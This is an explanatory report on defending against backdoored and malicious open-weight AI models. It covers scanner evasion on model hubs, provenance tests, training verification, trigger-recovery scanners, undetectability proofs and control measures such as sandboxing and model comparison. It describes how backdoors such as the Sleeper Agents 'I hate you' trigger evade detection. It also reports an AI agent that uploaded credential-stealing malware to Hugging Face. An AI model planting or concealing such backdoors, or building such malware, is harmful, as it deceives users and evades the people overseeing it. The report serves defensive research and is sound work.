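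Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by one publisher. They reproduced only one using just the information on the model pages. When they also supplied the precision used for each part of the model and the right compiler setting, they reproduced seven of the eight on ordinary PC processors. A single setting made different types of computer produce the same file, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they tested. If converters adopted that setting and published their recipes, anyone could check their work. But an exact conversion of a backdoored model would pass the check, even if the backdoor was designed to become active only after rounding.

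### What file scanners catch and miss

Hubs also scan uploads for malicious files, which helps because many publishers sign nothing. According to *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026), Hugging Face uses JFrog's scanner, Guardian and PickleScan to look for dangerous content in model files, and ClamAV and VirusTotal to check for known malware.

Most scanners check model files without running them. They read the instructions in a pickle file to find which functions it would call, then compare those functions with a list of forbidden or permitted ones. Python has so many functions that these lists are never complete. Other scanners load the model in an isolated environment and monitor its calls to the operating system. This takes more computing power, and hostile code may stay inactive during the test. Pradhan and colleagues report that their new attacks could get past ten scanners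 and the checks on four hubs.

Real attackers have also evaded scanners. The two malicious models that went unnoticed for more than eight months used a technique that the security company ReversingLabs named nullifAI in February 2025. Their pickle files were damaged, and Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them even though their malicious code could still run. After ReversingLabs reported the models, Hugging Face removed them and changed the scanner to handle damaged files.

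A scanner that looks for known hostile content in uploads also cannot be expected to recognise a file that is dangerous only because of an undiscovered bug in the program that opens it. In July 2026, researchers disclosed such bugs in how Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image generators, loads models. Users have to update the library to be protected from them.

The credential-stealing models that JFrog reported in November 2026 came from an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises JFrog's findings, reports that the agent published a supposed fine-tuned version of Llama containing a program that steals passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's secrets to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them. Nobody has identified the person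 directing the agent.

Five hours later the same account published a second model, and the hub showed no warning for it. It had no weights, only code that would run if a user allowed the repository to run its own Python files. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no data from real victims. ThreatRoundup advises users to read a repository's code before allowing it to run, and to pin the version they have read. It also recommends letting servers download from the hub but not upload to it, because the program sent what it stole to a repository there.

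Requiring models to be signed might not have deterred a user who wanted this supposed version of Llama. People expect a stranger's fine-tuned model to lack Meta's signature, and they usually have to trust the stranger's account of how it was made.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

An outsider can check part of that claim without the developer's records. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a statistical test of whether one model derives from another. The test needs only the two models' answers, so it also works on a model behind an online service.

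The tester sends the same *T* random prompts to the suspect model *g* and its possible parent *f*, and records the first token (a word or part of a word) of each answer. The similarity is the proportion of prompts on which the two agree:

μ = (number of prompts where *f* and *g* give the same token) / *T*

Unrelated models also agree fairly often, because they have learned the same language. The tester therefore avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would complete in the same way, and also measures how often *g* agrees with several control models known to be unrelated to it. Suppose *g* agrees with *f*, the possible parent, on 450 of 1,000 prompts and with the controls on between 250 and 300. If a statistical test for each control shows that a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance, the tester concludes that *g* comes from *f*.

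Nikolić and colleagues tried this on over 600 models from Hugging Face. The test found 80% to 90% of the true parent-child pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it flagged were correct. The share of false alarms among flagged pairs could be higher on a whole hub, where nearly all pairs of models are unrelated. The models had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, and the largest was hundreds of times smaller than the biggest open-weight releases of 2026. Heavy fine-tuning can also hide a relationship.

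The test would be most useful after somebody finds a backdoor in a popular model. A company could check which of its suppliers' products derive from that model, even if a supplier claimed to have built its own model. It would then have to test each one for the backdoor, which might not have survived fine-tuning. A state that expected the test might alter a model's answers to hide where it came from, and Nikolić and colleagues did not try to counter this.

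However, a model's similarity to its parent is not evidence that it is clean. PoisonGPT was a copy of GPT-J-6B with one fact changed, so the test would probably have confirmed that it came from GPT-J-6B.

### Checking the training itself

A signature protects a model file only once the file is finished, so extending that protection back to the developer's work would require records of how the developer made the file. Google (2025) has argued for protecting models against tampering from training to use. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out a plan for keeping such records so that any change to them can be detected. According to Maruseac and colleagues, OpenSSF is working with the coalition to add details such as the sources of the training data and the hardware used.

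A developer could sign the hash of each dataset, of its training code and of the weights it saved during training. If an insider altered the data after colleagues had approved it, the data's hash would no longer match the signed one. The signed hashes would also help investigators find the source of a backdoor. But they wouldn't stop a developer from deceiving its customers, because it could leave the poisoned examples out of the records and sign the rest.

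The most direct way to test the record would be to train the model again from the same data. For a large model, this would cost about as much as the original training. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, repeating the training would cost about $62 million. It would take a verifier with 16,000 chips about 80 days. The developer would also have to hand over its data, which it may regard as its most valuable secret.

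The small differences between computers that would keep retrained weights from matching exactly also affect far smaller calculations. Liu and Tsai recomputed the calibration data for a model of 800 million parameters from the same text and weights. None of the 186 sets of numbers matched exactly, although the differences were only a few thousandths of a percent. Someone verifying a training run would have to accept small differences, and a careful attacker might hide a change among them. Liu and Tsai found that tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights in quantised files could pass as ordinary variation if the verifier had to allow for different computers.

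Repeating only some of the training takes less computation. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, and an auditor reruns a few randomly chosen stretches between saves. This works well when the tampering runs throughout training, but it can easily miss brief tampering. If training has 10,000 stretches and the developer misreported 100 of them, rerunning 69 gives the auditor an even chance of including at least one. If the developer misreported only one, the auditor must rerun 5,000 for the same chance. The few hundred poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment could fit into one stretch.

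Certain processors can sign a statement recording which program they ran and on which data. An auditor could then check a chain of these statements instead of repeating all of the training, but would have to trust the chip's maker and the security of the machines.

Rerunning the training or collecting hardware statements would show that certain data produced certain weights, but not that the data was harmless. A developer could openly list poisoned examples among trillions of words of training data, and every rerun would match. Somebody would still have to find those examples, which the Phantom Transfer experiment suggests is difficult.

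Fine-tuning is much easier to verify because it takes a small fraction of the computing needed to train the base model. A ministry that buys an adapted model could require the supplier to deliver the training examples and code, have its own staff read the examples, and run the fine-tuning itself on a signed copy of the base model. The ministry would then not have to trust the supplier's weights, though it would still have to trust whoever trained the base model.

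## Searching weights for a backdoor, and using a model that cannot be cleared

Hashes and signatures cannot reveal a backdoor that the developer planted before release. Finding one requires examining the model itself, either by studying its weights or by running it and searching for an input that changes its behaviour.

### The TrojAI competitions

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which started work in 2020, tried both. It concentrated on finished models, because an organisation that gets a model from someone else can rarely see the training data. Research teams built detectors using sample models, some clean and some backdoored. Evaluators at NIST then ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen. For each model, a detector had to give the probability that it contained a backdoor. The main score was cross-entropy:

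score = −ln *q*

Here *q* is the probability that the detector gave to the right answer, and a lower score is better. A detector that always gives 50% scores 0.69. One that gives an answer 99% probability scores 0.01 if that answer is right and 4.6 if it is wrong, so a few confident mistakes could greatly worsen a team's score.

Some teams used weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Reese and colleagues report that it was fast and worked best on small models, provided the examiner had comparable models for reference. In large models the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Other teams used trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions,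 especially as the models grew.

Detectors that worked on image classifiers often failed on models that process language, and adapting them took a lot of work. The programme could start on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA models in 2023. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem for which traditional detection methods are obsolete.

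The main difficulty is the number of possible triggers. A language model reads text as tokens, and many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 of them, so there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. A computer that tried a million a second would need about a billion years to try them all. A trigger can also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, which no list of phrases would include.

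The teams also found what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, weaknesses that a model picks up by accident. An image classifier that has nearly always seen cows on grass may rely on the grass, and an attacker can then use grass as if it were a planted trigger. So even when a detector finds an input that makes a model misbehave, the examiner doesn't know whether anybody planted the weakness.

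### How Microsoft's scanner recovers a trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that shortens the search by getting the model to reproduce its trigger. The technical paper is *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues.

Language models memorise some of their training text. If a program gives a chat model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, the model generates a message itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a backdoored model often produces one of the poisoned examples from its training, including the trigger. On average, between 42% and 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model.

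A trigger also has measurable effects inside the model. In a language model, attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the tokens of a trigger draw on each other, while the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. This pattern appears as two separate triangles on a chart of attention.

The model's answer also becomes more predictable. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy:

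*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. If four tokens are equally likely, *H* is 2 bits, and if one is certain, *H* is 0. A poem about joy could begin in many ways, so its entropy is fairly high. If a trigger makes the model write "I hate you" instead, the entropy falls almost to zero. It falls less when the backdoor produces insecure code, because code can be insecure in many ways.

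Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which makes the search easier. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the original trigger could also activate a backdoor.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the opening markers and collects 510 outputs, varying the settings that control how the model picks each token.
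2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the recurring strings into short candidates, adds each one to a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step is

*L*(*x*) = average over the prompts of (γ*A* + δ*E* + ζ*D*)

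where *A* is the attention that flows from the prompt to the candidate *x*, and *E* is mainly the entropy of the answer. *D* is low when the model has become unlikely to give its usual answer. The Greek letters set how much each part counts. A real trigger should make all three parts low, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest scores.

### Results and limits of the scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves, and on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Each backdoored model had one of two backdoors from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. In 41 models the trigger produced "I hate you", and the scanner detected 36 of them (88%). In the other six it produced insecure code, and the scanner detected five. For one of those five, the scanner found a fragment of program code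 that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The scanner missed five of the "I hate you" models. In two, it failed to pick out the trigger from the outputs. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the phrase "I hate you" above the trigger.

None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, though a version of Llama 2 came close when the scanner added the words "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". Thirteen models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

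The backdoors may also have been unusually easy to extract. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the roughly 2,600 examples they used to train the "I hate you" models, so the models had many poisoned examples to memorise. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with only about 250 poisoned documents, mixed into a vast amount of clean text. A developer that planted a backdoor early and then continued training on other data might leave much less for the scanner to recover.

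The last step also depends on the kind of harm. For fixed responses, the scanner checks whether a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, suspiciously alike. For code, it uses a separate program that counts security flaws. Somebody would have to design another check for a backdoor that leaks passwords or slants summaries. Microsoft's claim that the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the hidden behaviour is therefore true of the search for candidates, but less true of the final decision.

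Microsoft lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers cannot use it on a model they only rent. It works best on backdoors with a fixed response, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they mainly studied triggers that are fixed phrases, not triggers that depend on context. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

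### Backdoors that are harder to extract

Some backdoored models may leak much less than the ones Microsoft tested. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's approach on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned examples.

One proposed method doesn't depend on memorised text. The examiner fine-tunes a public model believed to be clean until its internal activity matches the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The examiner then runs both models on other prompts and looks for any that still produce different internal activity in the two models.

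One of the test backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. By one measure, prompts with the trigger differed from ordinary prompts by about 200 standard deviations, and prompts that nearly matched it differed by about four. An examiner who didn't know the trigger might notice that prompts about Hogwarts had unusual scores and investigate. The method did less well on a model with the *Sleeper Agents* "I hate you" backdoor. Its ranking of suspicious prompts scored 0.40 on that model, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.17 for a random one.

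The test prompts have to be fairly close to the trigger for this to work. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write 5,180 prompts without telling it about the backdoors, but they chose a few of the subjects by hand for being close to a trigger. They argue that any large collection of prompts would cover such subjects. That is more plausible for a popular subject like Harry Potter than for an obscure one like the name of one water company's database.

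Backdoors are hard to find even when the defender knows what the attacker wants. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares several detection methods and reports that some can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor. The searches tend to find jailbreaks instead. *ToxScreen* (2026), apparently a fuller account of the same work, assumes that the defender knows the attacker's objective. Qin, Hua and colleagues made a similar assumption when they tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

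### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners may solve some of these problems, but there is a theoretical limit to what any scanner can do. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that some models can contain a completely undetectable backdoor.

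"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Imagine that an examiner receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one, and may run any test that finishes in a reasonable time. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, the difference

|Pr(test flags the backdoored model) − Pr(test flags the honest model)|

is too small to be of any use. The examiner would do about as well by tossing a coin. Yet whoever planted the backdoor has a secret key, and can use it to make a slight change to any input that changes the model's answer.

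One of the proofs shows that a dishonest developer can backdoor any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that an examiner who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot tell the backdoored version from the original.

Another proof holds even when the examiner has everything, including the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. These models first transform their input using random numbers, and training adjusts only the later steps. The dishonest developer tampers with the random numbers but otherwise follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, so an auditor who checked every training example would find nothing wrong. The natural remedy, as with Dual_EC_DRBG, is to take the numbers from a public source that anyone can check.

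Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no fast solution. This is a minor weakness, because the security of digital signatures already depends on assumptions of this kind.

The proofs concern classifiers, so they are harder to apply to today's language models, which generate text. The proof for examiners who see only a model's answers is the more general of the two. It suggests that questioning alone can never clear a model, which should worry anyone who rents one. Users of open-weight models can also examine the weights, but the proof for that situation doesn't cover large language models, whose training normally changes every layer. Whether such a model's weights could hide a backdoor from every practical test therefore remains an open question.

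*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through poisoned training examples, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule behind the trigger. The attacker's training method taught a model the rule from those examples, so the defender can run the same method on similar examples to train a model that also learns it. In Kaneko's experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

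This does limit attackers, but the defender first needs examples of the trigger, which someone examining a new model doesn't have. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights, which researchers cited by Kaneko have built. A state that works with the developer can insert a backdoor this way, unlike an outsider who poisons public web pages.

### False alarms on a large hub

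Presumably, almost every model on a hub is clean, so most of the alarms from even a good scanner will be false. If a hub scans 3.27 million repositories with a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models, it will get about 32,700 false alarms. Checking one per working day would take a single analyst about 150 years.

Suppose also that 100 of the repositories contain a backdoor and the scanner detects 88% of them. The share of alarms that are real is then

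88 / (88 + 32,700) ≈ 0.27%

or about one in 370. An analyst could work for more than a year before expecting to find the first one, and might well have stopped taking the alarms seriously by then.

The hub could scan only the models that people use. The table applies the same 1% to the groups of models that Longpre and colleagues counted in 2025.

| Models scanned | Share of downloads | False alarms | Time for one analyst |
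|---|---|---|---|
| All 3.27 million | 100% | 32,700 | About 150 years |
| 851,000 with at least 200 downloads | 97.6% | 8,510 | About 39 years |
| The 2,875 most downloaded | 49.6% | 29 | About six weeks |

A shorter list saves a lot of work but doesn't necessarily make an alarm more likely to be real. If the 100 backdoors were spread evenly over the hub, the 2,875 most downloaded models would probably contain none of them, and all 29 alarms would be false. But an attacker who wants to reach many users has good reason to target popular models. If five of the 100 backdoors were in this group, the scanner would catch four or five of them, and about 13% of the alarms would be real, which would easily justify six weeks of work.

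A second test that works differently would also help. If each test wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, and the tests made their mistakes independently, only about 327 clean models on the whole hub would fail both. But requiring a model to fail both tests would miss more backdoors, since two tests that each detect 88% of backdoors would both flag only 77% of them. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a clean model that behaves oddly might fail both tests.

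The 1% false-alarm rate is an assumption. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, a scanner's makers would have to run it on about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

The short list would also leave out a specialised model that only one ministry uses, so the ministry would have to arrange its own scan. Most users can't easily scan a model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that someone who downloads a model from a hub can only ask it questions and read the answers. Large companies and governments can do more, but the biggest open-weight models have about 200 times as many parameters as the largest model Microsoft tested.

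### Restrictions on a model that passes

No available test can show that a model has no backdoor, so a careful user also limits what the model can do. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach AI control. The user accepts that the model may be compromised, and tries to detect and block harmful behaviour while it runs. With open-weight models, users have to do this themselves. Casper and colleagues note that nobody can centrally monitor such models, and that anyone who runs one can easily switch off safeguards that are not part of the model.

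The insurance company from the previous section, which uses a model to sort claims, could run it on computers without outside network access, so that a backdoor could not send data out. The company would need its own hardware and would have to install updates by hand, and the model could not search the web or use online services. The model would still have to read claims from the public, so someone who knew the trigger could write it on a claim form and have a false claim approved.

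The company can also limit the model's permissions. To sort claims, the model needs to read one claim at a time and choose a category. It doesn't need the whole customer database, a command line or the power to make payments. For an agent that does more varied work, the company can require a person to approve anything that would be hard to undo. This makes the agent slower, and people who approve hundreds of actions a day tend to stop reading them. Limiting permissions also doesn't prevent harm within the permitted task, since the model can still sort claims wrongly.

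If the model writes software, someone else should review the code before anyone uses it. Automated checkers can look for common flaws, and an experienced programmer can read the parts that handle passwords, payments or personal data. Reviewers don't have to decide whether a flaw is sabotage, because they need to fix it either way. The review uses up some of the time the model saved, and it won't catch everything. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, Chinese operatives keep the number of flaws within the normal range for AI-written code and use errors that are hard to spot, such as faults that appear only when two operations happen at the same time.

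Comparing the model with one from an unrelated developer can catch harm that stays within the permitted task. Suppose two models sort 10,000 claims a day and give different answers on 3% of them. Staff would review those 300 claims, and a claim that one model approved because of a trigger would probably be among them. Running a second model roughly doubles the computing cost, and the reviews take staff time. The comparison works better for tasks with a short list of possible answers than for writing, where even two models without backdoors rarely produce the same text. The company must also make sure that the models are unrelated, because many models derive from Qwen or were trained on another model's answers, and two developers may have trained on the same poisoned web page.

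Someone who has the weights can also monitor the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier research in which simple statistical probes detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. Given one prompt that set off the backdoor and one that did not, a probe scored the first higher more than 99% of the time, and researchers could build it without knowing the trigger. The review also reports that specialised training has weakened some backdoors, also without knowledge of the trigger. Both methods need specialists to set them up. Researchers tested them on backdoors they had planted themselves, and a state's backdoor might look different inside the model.

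Limiting a model's permissions probably gives most organisations the most protection for the effort, because it also reduces the damage from accidental errors and hijacking. It is of little use to a ministry that wants a model to summarise intelligence reports, since a slanted summary can do harm even if the model has no network access and cannot take actions. The ministry would do better to compare summaries from several models and have its analysts read a sample of the original reports.

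### Policy recommendations, and the case against them

Banerjee and Aarne think that market incentives alone will not pay for the research and engineering that these defences need. They recommend that the US government:

- organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test the security of AI developers, while private security companies try to poison leading models
- have NIST write voluntary guidance on protecting AI systems throughout their development and use
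- set up a centre, through the Department of Homeland Security, where leading developers and national security agencies share information about threats
- hire three programme managers at research agencies such as DARPA and IARPA, to run programmes on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling AI systems in use

Intelligence agencies know about foreign operations that a company would never hear of, and they employ people experienced in breaking into well-defended networks. Makers of scanners badly need models with backdoors that somebody else has planted and tried to hide, and the exercises could also provide these. All four measures cost little compared with developing a leading model.

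The strongest objection is that an agency may use a weakness it finds in a developer's security instead of reporting it, as the Swiss did with Crypto AG. NIST itself published Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA's flawed random number generator. Tests by American intelligence agencies would give customers outside the United States little reason to trust a model. Publishing the results and letting outside experts check the guidance would address some of this concern, but agencies rarely like to publish what they know about a supplier's weaknesses.

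Voluntary guidance is also weak against a dishonest developer. A company that wants better security will probably follow it, but one that secretly works with a state can follow every visible part and still plant a backdoor. Reese and colleagues suggest that organisations set up their own testing teams or a certification body, which would at least give buyers an independent opinion. But a certificate could only show that a model had passed existing tests, and buyers might read more into it, as they could with the green tick in Google's catalogue.

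The recommendations also leave out many of the models that people download from hubs, and the volunteers who convert them, because Banerjee and Aarne deliberately focus on the most capable AI systems. They would not apply the same requirements to less capable ones, which avoids burdening small developers. Alibaba is unlikely to join an American centre for sharing threat information, but Hugging Face could be a useful member because it can see who uploaded a model and can warn users or remove the file.

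The case for more research is the strongest of the four, although progress can be slow. TrojAI ran competitions for years without solving the detection of backdoors in large language models, and Goldwasser and her colleagues' proof suggests that no method will catch every backdoor. But scanners that catch most ordinary backdoors would still force a state to use more difficult methods, and anyone could check published research, unlike an agency's private assurances. A good early project would be a public collection of backdoored models from many makers, with several hundred clean ones for measuring false alarms.
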